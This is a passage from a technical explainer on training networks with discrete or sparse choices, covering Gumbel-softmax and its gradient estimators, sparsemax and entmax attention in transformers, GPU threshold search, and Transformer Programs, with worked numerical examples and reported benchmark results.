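This is the softmax formula. In the example Z is 7.257, so "funny" wins with probability 2.226/7.257, or 0.307.

Huijben and colleagues explain the result more intuitively with the example of a poster presentation, where students arrive at an average rate of eight an hour and professors at two an hour, all independently. The first visitor is then a student with probability 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8. In the trick, exp(zᵢ) corresponds to an arrival rate. Taking minus the logarithm of a waiting time gives a score plus Gumbel noise, so the shortest wait corresponds to the highest perturbed score.

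If the noise were normally distributed, the winning probabilities would no longer equal the softmax weights. *The Concrete Distribution* notes that they would also have no closed-form expression.

### Replacing the largest score with a softmax

The trick does not yet produce a gradient. Once the noise is fixed, picking the highest total is the take-the-largest rule again, which gives the scores no training signal. Jang and colleagues and *The Concrete Distribution* therefore replace that rule with a softmax at temperature T:

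pᵢ = exp((zᵢ + Gᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + Gⱼ)/T)

With the noise from the table above, the weights are as follows.

| T | wonderful | funny | film | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.279 | 0.303 | 0.207 | 0.211 |
| 1 | 0.338 | 0.504 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.667 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For any fixed noise, these weights are a smooth function of the scores. Backpropagation treats the noise as a constant and differentiates the softmax as usual.

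The zeros in the last row come from rounding. At T = 0.1, "film" has a weight of about 5.5 billionths and "the" about 15 billionths. As with ordinary softmax, every weight is positive at any temperature above zero. The weights become exactly one and zero only in the limit as T goes to zero, or when a program rounds them.

Dividing by T doesn't change which total is highest, so "funny" has the largest weight in every row. At any temperature, therefore, the probability that a word gets the largest weight equals its softmax probability. Its average weight over many draws, however, approaches the softmax probability only as T falls, and the words' average weights become more equal as T rises.

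A softmax at a low temperature would also give sharp weights without any noise. At T = 0.1, "wonderful" would get 0.982 every time. With the noise, "film" gets the largest weight in about 15 per cent of draws, so training also tests what happens when the network relies on that word. This is an advantage over sparsemax, which gives the score of "film" no gradient here. The noise is only a partial safeguard, because a word with a very low score will almost never get the largest weight.

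### Choosing the temperature

Relaxed weights blend words together, and a network trained with them can learn to rely on the blends. Suppose the correct output is 0.75. An equal blend of "wonderful" and "funny" gives exactly that, but any one word alone is off by at least 0.25. A network trained at a high temperature could settle on the blend and then do worse when it has to pick one word.

*The Concrete Distribution* describes the same risk in terms of information. A choice among n options can carry at most log₂(n) bits, but a vector of precise weights can carry much more. The paper proves that if the temperature T is at most 1/(n − 1), the distribution of the weights has no peak in the interior of the simplex. For four words, that limit is one third. Huijben and colleagues report that the best temperature in practice was often higher.

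Low temperatures make the gradients erratic. The slope of a weight p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p)/T. At T = 0.1, this is about 0.18 for "funny" in the draw above, where the top two totals are 0.4 apart. It would be 2.5 if they were tied and about 0.0005 if they were 1 apart. At this temperature, most draws contribute almost nothing to the gradient and a few contribute a great deal. At T = 1, the slope never exceeds 0.25.

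Raising the temperature T generally lowers the variance of the gradient estimate but increases its bias. The bias is the gap between the estimate's average over many draws and the true gradient, and the variance measures how much the estimate changes from one draw to the next. Averaging more draws reduces the variance but not the bias.

A common compromise is to anneal the temperature T, starting high and lowering it during training. For their image model, Jang and colleagues set T to exp(−rt) after t training steps, with a floor of 0.5. They tried r = 0.0001 and r = 0.00001, which reach the floor after about 7,000 and 69,000 steps. In another experiment they kept T at 1, and *The Concrete Distribution* used fixed temperatures throughout. Huijben and colleagues found that later researchers mostly either fixed T between 0.1 and 1 or annealed it from a starting value between 1 and 5 to a final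 value between 0.1 and 0.5.

The trade-off between bias and variance gets harder to manage when one choice feeds into the next, as in networks with many layers of such choices. *Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) measured this in a simulation that runs over many time steps. At T = 1, the individual gradient estimates stayed close together, but their average drifted further from the true gradient with every step.

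### The straight-through version

Some networks cannot work with blends at all. Jang and colleagues give the example of an agent that must choose one of several actions. For these cases they proposed a straight-through estimator, which uses the discrete choice in the forward pass and the slopes of the relaxed weights in the backward pass. A program can do this in one line, by computing

relaxed weights − copy of relaxed weights + discrete choice

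and treating the copy and the discrete choice as constants. The first two terms cancel, so the output is exactly the discrete choice, but the slope of the first term remains.

In the example, the forward pass uses the weights (0, 1, 0, 0), so the output is 0.5 and the error is 0.25. Raising the output slightly lowers the error by about the same amount, so the slopes of the error with respect to the four weights are −1, −0.5, 0 and 0. Backpropagating these through the relaxed weights at T = 1 gives slopes of −0.139, 0.045, 0.044 and 0.049 for the four scores. Gradient descent therefore raises the score of "wonderful" and lowers the other three, even though the forward pass gave "wonderful" a weight of 0.

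The straight-through version gives exact zeros in the forward pass at any temperature. However, the program calculates how the error responds to the weights at the hard weights, and how the weights respond to the scores at the relaxed weights. According to Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, nobody has shown that the result is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of any quantity. The fully relaxed version gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient for the relaxed network.

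Lowering T brings the two sets of weights closer together in most draws, but *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), a paper on image generation, argues that the bias doesn't necessarily disappear as T goes to zero. The bias can remain because, when T is very low, nearly all of the gradient comes from draws in which two totals almost tie. In those draws the relaxed weights are split between two items, while the forward pass uses only one of them.

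Whether the straight-through version helps depends on the network. It did worse than the relaxed version when Jang and colleagues trained a model of digit images. But it helped in *GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which turns recordings of human movement into sequences of discrete codes. Without the straight-through step, the final validation error rose from 0.359 to 0.991, and 323 of the 512 available codes went unused.

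### The older alternative: REINFORCE

Before Gumbel-softmax, the standard way to train a random choice was REINFORCE, also called the score-function estimator. Xu and colleagues used a rule of this type for hard attention in their captioning network. It relies on the fact that the slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The slope of the expected error is therefore

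Σᵢ f(i) · (slope of pᵢ) = Σᵢ pᵢ · f(i) · (slope of log pᵢ)

The right-hand side is an average over random draws. The network can draw one word i, measure the error, and use f(i) times the slope of log pᵢ as its estimate. These estimates are exactly correct on average, and the method needs no gradient from the rest of the network.

REINFORCE estimates have high variance. In the example, the true slope for the score of "funny" is −0.019, but a single estimate is 0 if the draw is "wonderful", 0.173 if it is "funny", and −0.307 if it is "film" or "the". Many estimates have to be averaged to recover the small true value. Subtracting the average error from f(i) reduces the variance of the estimates without changing their mean.

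REINFORCE also uses less information from each draw. After drawing "funny", it uses only the error, 0.25, so it lowers the score of "funny" and raises all the others, including those of "film" and "the", which are worse choices. The straight-through estimate from the same draw lowers the scores of "film" and "the", because it also uses the fact that a higher output would have reduced the error.

Jang and colleagues compared the methods by using each to train a variational autoencoder on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. This network learns to encode each image as random variables, here 20 variables that each take one of ten values, and to reconstruct the image from them. The score is a bound on how improbable new images are under the model, measured in nats (units of natural logarithm), and lower is better. At test time, the network used discrete choices regardless of the training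 method.

| Training method | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 110.6 |
| Straight-through, without Gumbel noise | 110.9 |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | 107.8 |
| Gumbel-softmax | 101.5 |

The 9.1-nat gap between REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax corresponds to a factor of about 9,000 in the bound on each image's probability. Gumbel-softmax can also be much faster than trying every option. In a digit classifier trained on 100 labelled images and 50,000 unlabelled ones, accuracy was 92.6 per cent when summing over all ten classes and 92.4 per cent with Gumbel-softmax. Gumbel-softmax ran twice as fast with ten classes and 9.9 times as fast with 100.

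These figures are from 2016, and REINFORCE looks better with stronger methods of reducing its variance. *The Concrete Distribution* compared the relaxation with VIMCO, a relative of REINFORCE that draws several samples and evaluates each one against the others. With five samples, VIMCO did better on a linear model of MNIST, with 101.9 nats to the relaxation's 104.9 (lower is better), but the relaxation did better on a nonlinear model, with 89.5 to VIMCO's 91.4.

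### Averaging over the noise

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the noise or bias of straight-through estimates. Paulus and colleagues built on the fact that many different noise vectors produce the same choice. In the example draw, "funny" would also have won if its noise had been 0.7 rather than 0.9. The forward pass would have been the same, but the relaxed weights, and therefore the gradient, would have differed. Some of the gradient's variation is therefore unrelated to which word the network chose.

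Their method, Gumbel-Rao, removes it by averaging. The program first draws the winning word i. It then draws K sets of perturbed scores from among those in which i wins, and averages the slopes of the relaxed weights over them. This is possible because the conditional distribution has a simple form. If each E is an independent random number from the standard exponential distribution, the winner's perturbed score is

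log Z − log Eᵢ

and that of every other word j is

−log(Eⱼ/exp(zⱼ) + Eᵢ/Z)

The second expression is always lower than the first, so i is always chosen. The rest of the network runs only once, however large K is. By the Rao–Blackwell theorem, the averaged estimate has the same mean as the original and no more variance.

Gumbel-Rao helps most at low temperatures, where variance is the main problem. Paulus and colleagues tested it on ListOps, a set of nested arithmetic expressions whose answers are single digits. The network had to choose the order in which to combine the symbols. On the shortest expressions, averaging over ten sets raised accuracy from 38.8 to 66.4 per cent at T = 0.01, but only from 65.8 to 66.7 per cent at T = 1. Averaging cannot reduce the bias at a given temperature, but it makes lower temperatures usable. In their MNIST experiments, the best models trained at an average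 temperature of 0.35 with Gumbel-Rao and 0.65 without it.

### Reducing the bias with ReinMax

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Discrete and Backpropagation*, worked out where the bias of the plain straight-through estimator comes from. The plain version draws a word and uses the slopes of the ordinary softmax weights, with no Gumbel noise in the backward pass. The true slope for the score of word k can be written as

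Σᵢ Σⱼ pⱼ · (f(i) − f(j)) · (slope of pᵢ)

Here i and j each run over all the words, and the last factor is the slope of pᵢ with respect to the score of word k. For each pair, the formula includes how much the error would change if the network switched from word j to word i. Liu and colleagues proved that the straight-through estimator, on average, replaces each of these changes with a straight-line extrapolation from word j.

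In the example, the error falls at a rate of 1 when the output is 0.5. The output for "wonderful" is 0.5 higher than for "funny", so extrapolating at that rate predicts that the error will fall by 0.5. It falls by only 0.25, because the curve flattens as the output approaches 1.

ReinMax instead uses the average of the slopes at both ends. The slope is −1 at "funny" and 0 at "wonderful", so the average is −0.5, and multiplying by 0.5 gives the correct change of −0.25. The result is exact here because the error is a parabola. For other curves it is an approximation, but usually a closer one. ReinMax produces this average over many draws, without running the network on both words in each draw. If D is the discrete choice and p the softmax weights, it passes the slope of the error through a softmax Jacobian evaluated at the midpoint (p + D)/2, doubles the result, and subtracts half of the ordinary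 straight-through estimate.

With only four words, the mean and spread of each method are easy to calculate. The table gives them for the score of "funny" at T = 1.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | −0.019 | 0 |
| REINFORCE | −0.019 | 0.176 |
| REINFORCE, average error subtracted | −0.019 | 0.122 |
| Plain straight-through | +0.026 | 0.027 |
| ReinMax | −0.019 | 0.078 |

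The straight-through estimates vary least, but their average has the wrong sign. Training with them would lower the score of "funny" when it should rise slightly. ReinMax gets the average right, but its estimates have nearly three times the spread.

On six versions of the MNIST task, Liu and colleagues measured an average training loss of 103.2 nats for ReinMax, 105.2 for straight-through Gumbel-softmax, 107.1 for Gumbel-Rao and 116.7 for plain straight-through. ReinMax took no more time than the simpler methods. It also beat recent methods related to REINFORCE on image models. REINFORCE did better on simpler problems with fewer choices or larger batches of data, where its variance matters less and its lack of bias matters more.

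They also found that the best temperature, T, depends on the method. Estimators that use Gumbel noise worked best with T at 1 or below, since lower values reduce their bias. Plain straight-through and ReinMax worked best with T at 1 or above, because in those methods T doesn't control the bias in the same way and only smooths the estimates.

Wang and Bui (2026) tried to reduce the variance of ReinMax in *Beyond ReinMax*. In one trained model, they measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for plain straight-through, about the same ratio as in the four-word example. They traced the difference to the midpoint term, which changes with every draw. Their ReinMax-Rao replaces the estimate in that term with a Gumbel-Rao average, which lowers the variance but adds some bias. ReinMax-CV keeps the original term and corrects it with a control variate, a noisy quantity that tends to rise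 and fall with the estimate. The method subtracts this quantity, then adds back a steadier estimate of its mean.

One of the two new methods had the lowest test loss in five of six MNIST settings, and ReinMax had the lowest in the other. The improvements over ReinMax were all below 0.7 nats, and the averaging makes the new methods about three times slower. Wang and Bui also tried weighting the two slopes unequally, but equal weights worked best. They conclude that greater accuracy would require information that takes a lot of computation to get, such as second derivatives.

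The gains since 2016 are therefore modest, and most of the evidence comes from small models of digit images. None of these comparisons involved attention in a transformer, where the choices are spread over many heads and layers.

### How does it compare with sparsemax?

After training, a network can either keep drawing random choices or drop the noise and take the item with the highest score. Huijben and colleagues found that most researchers who reported their method dropped the noise, including some working on hard attention. *GeoMotionGPT* also drops it, so that the same movement always produces the same codes. In the review example, a network without noise would pick "wonderful" every time, while one that kept sampling would pick "funny" in 31 per cent of runs.

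This affects how to read the weights as an explanation. In the example draw at T = 0.1, "funny" had a weight of 0.982 and "wonderful" 0.018 only because of the noise, and another draw could have reversed them. The softmax probabilities behind the draws are stable, but they are never zero, so they don't pick out a short list of words. A sparsemax weight is the same each time and is the share that the item's value has in the average. When a Gumbel-softmax network makes a fully discrete choice, one item has all the weight, so the weights can't show that two words mattered together. Selectors that make a separate keep-or-drop choice for each word avoid that limit.

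| | Sparsemax | Gumbel-softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Random? | No. The same scores always give the same weights. | Yes. Each draw of the noise gives new weights. |
| Where exact zeros come from | The projection gives zero to every score at or below the threshold τ. | The relaxed weights are never zero. Zeros appear only when a program replaces them with a discrete choice. |
| Items with nonzero weight | One or more, depending on the scores | All of them in the relaxed version, exactly one in the discrete version |
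| Gradient | Exact for the network in use, but zero for excluded items | Unbiased for the relaxed network, biased for the discrete one. The straight-through version is also biased. |
| Meaning of a weight | The item's share of the weighted average | In one draw, an approximate yes or no. The underlying softmax weight is the probability of choosing the item. |
| At test time | The same calculation as in training | Usually the highest-scoring item without noise, sometimes a random draw |

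## How are transformers with sparsemax or entmax in every layer trained?

A transformer converts scores into weights once for every position in every head of every layer. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (Correia, Niculae and Martins, 2019) describes the first transformers that use entmax for all of these conversions. Gradient descent works as before, but a zero weight also affects the training of the layers below it, and the program has to find a separate threshold for each conversion.

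### The backward pass

Peters and colleagues derived one formula for the backward pass that covers the whole entmax family. Let rᵢ = pᵢ^(2 − α) for each item in the support and rᵢ = 0 for the others. If gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, the slope with respect to score i is

rᵢ × (gᵢ − Σⱼ rⱼgⱼ / Σⱼ rⱼ)

In softmax, r is the weight itself. In sparsemax, r is 1 for every word with a nonzero weight, and in 1.5-entmax it is the square root of the weight. In the film review example, if "film" had a value of 2, the output would rise by about 0.24 per unit increase in the word's score under 1.5-entmax, compared with 0.165 under softmax and zero under sparsemax, which gives the word no weight.

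An excluded word also loses the gradient through its value vector, because that gradient is proportional to the word's attention weight. When the weight is zero, the layers below get no signal through this head about how to change the hidden state at that position.

These losses combine over several layers. The error at one position can affect the processing of another only through a chain of nonzero weights, one per layer. The direct connections between layers also link each position to itself. For a text of 1,000 words and a network of four layers with one head each, softmax leaves 10¹² chains leading back from each output position. If every position gave nonzero weight to only ten words, there would be 10⁴.

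Vasylenko and colleagues see this reduction as an advantage. The products of the weights along each chain add up to one over all the chains. The average product is therefore 10⁻¹² under softmax and 10⁻⁴ with ten-word supports, so a distant word that stays connected can get a much stronger signal. In an eight-layer network on a copying task, they measured substantially larger gradients with entmax than with softmax.

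The disadvantage is that a word outside every chain gets no gradient from that output, even if it would have been useful. But a word has many chances to stay connected, because each head has its own support and one head is enough to form a link.

### Why 1.5-entmax is often preferred

One reason is that the slopes of 1.5-entmax have no sudden jumps, which Gonçalves and colleagues proved for every α between 1 and 2. It also gives nonzero weight to more words than sparsemax does. In the German-to-English translation networks that Peters and colleagues trained, 1.5-entmax gave nonzero weight to an average of 5.55 source positions, compared with 3.75 for sparsemax and 24.25 for softmax.

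Those networks were recurrent, and 1.5-entmax gave the best translations in all six language directions. From English to German, for example, it scored 22.42 BLEU, against 21.86 for softmax and 20.82 for sparsemax. BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. But each network used the same map for attention and for choosing output words, and the output map mattered more.

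*AdaSplash* (Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It further trained two pretrained transformers, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, with sparse attention and tested them on finding relevant documents. 1.5-entmax beat sparsemax in seven of eight comparisons. It also beat softmax on all four tests with ModernBERT, but results with RoBERTa were mixed.

### Letting each head learn its own α

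Some heads attend to a single neighbouring word and others gather information from a whole phrase, so one value of α may not suit them all. The translation model that Correia and colleagues used has 144 heads, too many to tune by hand, so they trained a separate α for each head, restricted to values between 1 and 2, along with the model's other parameters.

This requires the slope of each weight with respect to α. The difficulty is that the cut-off c has no general formula and moves whenever α changes. But the weights must always sum to one, and differentiating that condition shows how fast c moves. For an item in the support, the result is

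slope of pᵢ = (pᵢ − qᵢ)/(α − 1)² + (hᵢ − qᵢ Σⱼ hⱼ)/(α − 1)

where qᵢ = rᵢ/Σⱼ rⱼ and hᵢ = −pᵢ log pᵢ. At α = 1.5, the slopes for the review are 0.272 for "wonderful", 0.022 for "funny" and −0.293 for "film". Raising α slightly would move weight from "film" to the other two. With the original values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the output would rise, so if a higher output reduced the error, training would raise α and make the head sparser. If "film" had a value of 2, the output would fall, and training would lower α instead. The slope is zero for words outside the support, so α gets no direct signal that a head is leaving out something useful.

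Correia and colleagues compared this adaptive version with softmax and with a fixed α of 1.5. The table gives BLEU scores.

| Translation | Training sentence pairs | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Learned α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 200,000 | 29.79 | 29.83 | 29.90 |
| Japanese to English | 300,000 | 21.57 | 22.13 | 21.74 |
| Romanian to English | 600,000 | 32.70 | 33.10 | 32.89 |
| English to German | 4.5 million | 26.02 | 25.89 | 26.93 |

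Sparse attention did not noticeably harm translation, but it is less clear whether it helped. Peters and colleagues had seen repeated runs of their own networks differ by up to 0.37 points, and most of the gaps here are about that size or smaller, except for a gain of 0.91 for English to German. Training ran at 90 per cent of the speed of softmax with α fixed at 1.5 and at 75 per cent with learned α.

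The values of α started at random, and most of them fell at first. After about a thousand steps some rose again, including one that had fallen to 1.3 and ended near 2. Correia and colleagues suggest that dense attention is more useful while the network is still uncertain, which fits with excluded words losing gradients. Gonçalves and colleagues later used a similar schedule, raising α steadily from 1 over the first half of their further training of RoBERTa and ModernBERT.

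By the end of training, the encoder heads had split into a very sparse group, with α near 2, and a denser group, with α between 1 and 1.5. The decoder heads formed a single group and were generally denser, perhaps because they had fewer words to attend to.

Exact zeros also made it easier to see what individual heads were doing. Several heads attended almost entirely to the previous word or word piece, with a median weight of 93.5 per cent in the softmax model and 95.9 per cent in the adaptive one. A sparse head in the first layer, with α = 1.91, grouped the pieces of split words. On a measure of this behaviour, two heads in the adaptive model scored 88.5 and 89.8 per cent, while no head in the softmax model scored above 80 per cent.

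For question words such as "what", another head put 99.5 per cent of its weight on the question mark at the end of the sentence. Sparsity was not necessary for this role, since the head's α was only 1.05 and a softmax head put 98.5 per cent of its weight there. Correia and colleagues drew these descriptions from inspecting the weights, and they present them as an account of how heads behave rather than as explanations of the model's predictions.

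*Adaptive Transformers for Learning Multimodal Representations* (2020) also used learned α, in networks that combine text and images, and *Adaptive Sparse and Monotonic Attention for Transformer-based Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) used it for speech. But a fixed value was simpler and faster, and *Predicting Attention Sparsity in Transformers* (2021) called 1.5 a popular choice. The recent language models with entmax attention also fix α at 1.5, though in some of them each head learns how to scale its scores, which also controls sparsity.

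### Finding the threshold on a GPU

Entmax was too slow for larger models until recently. A GPU has a small, fast memory and a larger, slower one, and moving data between them often takes longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention, a widely used program for softmax attention, reduces this movement by working through the scores in blocks and never storing the full table of weights. This works because it can add up the softmax denominator one block at a time. Entmax can't compute any final weight until it has found the cut-off, which depends on all the scores in the row.

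Bisection, the simplest way to search for the cut-off, passes over all the scores each time it halves the interval that contains the cut-off. In one test, bisection took 23 iterations to reach the limit of the computer's precision, and the program AdaSplash took three.

AdaSplash uses Halley's method, which also takes into account how steeply the total falls and how that slope changes. If f is the sum of the weights minus one, the next guess is

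c − 2ff′ / (2f′² − ff″)

For the review with 1.5-entmax, the search for the cut-off starts at −0.3, where the weights add up to 0.905. One Halley step moves it to −0.3614, which is correct to four decimal places, whereas bisection would move it to −0.55. If a Halley step lands outside the interval that must contain the cut-off, AdaSplash uses bisection for that round.

Once it has a good estimate of each cut-off, AdaSplash skips every block that contains only zero weights, in both the forward and the backward pass. Gonçalves and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). A training step took 0.98 seconds with softmax and FlashAttention-2, 1.03 with AdaSplash, 3.61 with sorting and 7.78 with bisection. The models trained with softmax and AdaSplash were about equally accurate.

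AdaSplash-2 needs fewer rounds because it starts from the binned guess for the threshold. In Gonçalves and colleagues' tests on an A6000 GPU, it was at least as fast as FlashAttention-2 when more than about 60 per cent of the blocks were empty, and more than twice as fast in the sparsest cases. Most of the gain comes from the backward pass. The forward pass is still slower for shorter sequences because the program reads all the keys several times before it can compute an output.

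Zeros save time only when they fill a whole block, because the program processes 64 queries and 64 keys together and can skip a block only if all 4,096 of its weights are zero. Gonçalves and colleagues measured speed at sparsity levels taken from a trained language model, but they used a layer chosen for its high sparsity, so a whole model would probably gain less. They also didn't compare the program with FlashAttention-3, a faster softmax program for newer GPUs.

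### Long inputs

Vasylenko and colleagues used entropy to describe how softmax attention fades over long texts. The entropy of attention over n words is at most log n. Under softmax with bounded scores, the ratio of the entropy to this maximum approaches 1 as n grows. Under entmax, the entropy can't exceed the logarithm of the number of words with nonzero weight, so attention stays concentrated if that number grows slowly enough. This depends on the scores, and entmax doesn't guarantee it.

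The opposite problem can also occur. In a longer text the highest score is likely to stand out more, because there are more chances of an extreme value. For independent, normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n). Entmax with a fixed scale may then select too few words. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore multiply the scores by a factor that depends on length:

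δ + β(log n)^γ

Each head computes β and γ from the hidden state at the query's position. A negative γ shrinks the scores as the text gets longer, and γ = −½ with δ = 0 exactly offsets the growth of the gap. The combination is called ASEntmax.

They tested it on associative recall, where a model has to find the values that go with given keys. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens and tested them on sequences up to 1,024 times as long. They also trained language models with 420 million parameters on passages of 2,048 tokens and tested them on passages of 16,000 tokens. The table includes a version of softmax with its own length-dependent scaling. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

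| Method | Recall at 4,096 tokens (%) | Recall at 65,536 tokens (%) | Perplexity on scientific papers, 16,000 tokens | Finding a hidden item in 16,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 97.8 | 3.0 | 12.71 | 0.8 |
| Softmax with scaling | 98.3 | 26.7 | 12.31 | 75.2 |
| 1.5-entmax | 92.7 | 9.3 | 10.07 | 1.2 |
| ASEntmax | 99.6 | 95.3 | 10.01 | 97.4 |

Sparsity alone accounts for almost all of the improvement in perplexity but does little for retrieval. Plain entmax was worse than softmax at recalling items from 4,096 tokens and nearly as bad as softmax at finding the hidden item. Scaling accounted for most of the improvement in retrieval, though the best results at the greatest lengths needed both scaling and sparsity. Scaled softmax was better than ASEntmax at copying sequences 64 times the training length, with 95.8 per cent to 86.6, and no method could sort sequences eight times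 the training length.

### Top-k selection

A simpler way to get exact zeros is to keep the k highest scores, apply softmax to those and ignore the rest. In the review, with k = 2, "wonderful" gets a weight of 0.599 and "funny" 0.401. If the score of "film" rises from 0.79 to 0.81, just past the 0.8 of "funny", the weight of "film" jumps from 0 to 0.404, the weight of "funny" drops to 0, and the output falls from 0.80 to 0.60. Under sparsemax, the same change moves each weight by less than 0.02, because a word's weight grows gradually from zero as it enters the support.

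Neither method gives excluded words a gradient. Under top-k, the gradients of the surviving words also don't show when another word is about to displace them. Gonçalves and colleagues argue that such sudden changes can make training unstable. But they also list DeepSeek-V3.2, a large language model, as using top-k, so the changes evidently don't rule it out at large scale. A practical benefit of a fixed k is that the amount of computation is known in advance.

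The drawback of a fixed k is that the number of relevant words varies. Vasylenko and colleagues found that with k = 32, recall accuracy fell to 6.2 per cent at four times the training length, where softmax and entmax still scored 100. But at reversing sequences, also at four times the training length, top-k scored 57.0 per cent, compared with 28.5 for plain entmax and 96.4 for ASEntmax.

### Accuracy at up to a billion parameters

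The largest models in these experiments have 1 billion parameters, far fewer than leading language models. Gonçalves and colleagues trained them on 50 billion tokens with softmax or 1.5-entmax, and with one of two methods for representing word order, RoPE or NAPE. RoPE, a common method, rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. In NAPE, half of the heads penalise distant words and the other half get no explicit information about position. The long-text scores below come from versions trained on passages of 32,000 tokens in the last fifth of training.

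| Model | Short-text tasks (%) | Long-text tasks, 32,000 tokens (%) | Learning from examples in a 32,000-token prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, RoPE | 52.5 | 27.3 | 38.2 |
| Entmax, RoPE | 51.2 | 23.4 | 39.3 |
| Softmax, NAPE | 53.0 | 36.8 | 46.1 |
| Entmax, NAPE | 53.1 | 39.4 | 62.2 |

On short texts, entmax scores almost the same as softmax with NAPE and 1.3 points lower with RoPE. The large gain is in learning from examples, and it appears only with NAPE. Entmax does much better than softmax on some long-text tasks and much worse on others, which the average doesn't show. With NAPE, it scored 45.8 per cent against softmax's 3.3 at picking out the most frequent words, but 76.0 against 98.0 on one test of finding a hidden item. Replacing softmax in a finished model without further training cut the short-text average from 53.0 to 42.2, although training on 2 billion more tokens restored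 it.

Results for images are also encouraging. Su (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Better Token Interaction*, used 1.5-entmax in every layer of a small vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and treats them like words. Su argues that under softmax, information about the whole image spreads into patches where it doesn't belong, because this helps the network to recognise images. With entmax, classification accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 69.5 to 70.1 per cent. The score on a test of marking the outlines of objects rose from 42.8 to 48.8, and scores on two similar tests rose by 2.1 and 1.1 points. Su tested only one model design and did not repeat the training with different random seeds. Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, applied entmax to a frozen model and found that it helped most where attention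 was diffuse and could make results worse where attention was already concentrated.

The speed gains so far apply mainly to training. When generating text, a language model produces one token at a time, and finding the cut-off still takes several passes over the keys of all earlier tokens. Gonçalves and colleagues left a fully optimised program for this stage to future work. *EntmaxKV* (2026) addresses the problem with a decoding method that uses the fact that only tokens above the cut-off contribute to the output.

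## How are multi-layer Gumbel-softmax models trained, and what is lost when their choices become discrete?

The film-review example involved a single choice among four words, but a transformer can contain hundreds of discrete choices, with the outcome of one becoming the input to the next. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) used Gumbel-softmax to train such transformers. They restricted the parts of the network so heavily that a fixed procedure can rewrite each finished network as a Python program. The program follows the same steps as the discrete network, so it is a faithful explanation of that network by construction. But gradient descent trains a smooth version of the network, and the discrete version can behave quite differently.

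### Restricting a transformer to readable steps

A hidden state in an ordinary transformer mixes information from many words in the same set of numbers. Friedman and colleagues replaced it with a list of named variables. Each variable has k possible values, and the network stores it as a one-hot vector, with a one for the current value and zeros elsewhere. Every position starts with two variables, its token and its position number. Each attention head then adds one new variable in its own slot, leaving the old ones unchanged. With L layers of H heads, each position ends up with 2 + L × H variables.

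Every head has three gates, one-hot vectors that select its query, key and value variables. It also has a predicate matrix, a k × k table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row. The row for a query value shows which key value matches it. The attention score is 1 for a matching position and 0 for any other.

The head then applies hard attention and copies the value from a single matching position. If several positions match, it uses the nearest. If none match, it uses the first position, which holds a start marker. The new variable therefore always has exactly one value.

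For tasks that require counting, Friedman and colleagues added numerical heads, which sum over all the matching positions. Feed-forward layers, the small networks that process each position separately, read only two variables here, so a lookup table can describe each layer completely. The final classifier looks up a learned number, still an ordinary decimal, for each variable and possible answer, adds up the numbers for each answer, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

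### Following an answer through two layers

The simplest example in the paper uses sequences of alternating letters and numbers that end in a letter. The model has to output the number that followed that final letter earlier, or "unknown" if the letter is new. For "b3c4a3c", the answer is 4. The network has two layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers, and k = 10.

In the trained network, the first head uses the position number as both query and key, and the token as value. Its predicate matrix matches each position to the one before it, so the head copies the previous token. The second head uses the token as both query and value, and the first head's output as key. Its predicate matrix matches each letter to itself.

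| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 | c |
| First head's output (previous token) | start | start | b | 3 | c | 4 | a | 3 |

At position 7 the token is "c", so the second head attends to a position where the first head's output is "c". Only position 4 matches, so the head copies the token there, which is "4". If the last letter had been "d", no position would have matched, and the head would have copied the start marker, which the classifier can translate into "unknown". The program got every held-out example right.

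The second head puts all of its attention weight on position 4, but that position matched only because of the "c" at position 3. Someone who looked only at this head's weights would miss the "c", even though the weights are as sparse as possible. The gates and the first head's rule show how the "c" led to the match.

The code also contains a small mistake. The first head's rule for position 9, the last possible position, points to position 0 instead of position 8. The mistake never affects an answer, because position 9 always holds the final letter and nothing uses the first head's output there.

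### Training the discrete choices

Even this small network has 26 discrete choices, because each head has three gates and ten rows in its predicate matrix. Each gate in the first head has two variables to choose from, and each gate in the second has three, so there are 2³ × 3³ × 10²⁰ possible networks, or about 2 × 10²².

Friedman and colleagues searched this space by gradient descent, giving an adjustable score to every option of every choice. At each training step, they used Gumbel-softmax at temperature T to turn the scores into a blended setting for each gate and each row. They ran a batch of examples through the resulting network and adjusted the scores by backpropagation. They replaced each head's choice of a position with another Gumbel-softmax.

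The soft model uses these blended choices, and the hard model replaces each blend with its best-scoring option. Training starts at T = 3, where the soft model's choices are very blurred. If we leave out the noise and the preference for near positions, a match among eight positions gets an attention weight of 0.17 and each of the others gets 0.12. At T = 0.1, the match gets 0.9997. Friedman and colleagues lowered T from 3 to 0.01 over 250 epochs (passes through the training data), multiplying it by a constant factor at each step, so it halved about every 30 epochs.

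The conversion program then takes the highest-scoring option for each choice, turns each predicate matrix into a series of if-statements, and writes out each feed-forward layer as a lookup table.

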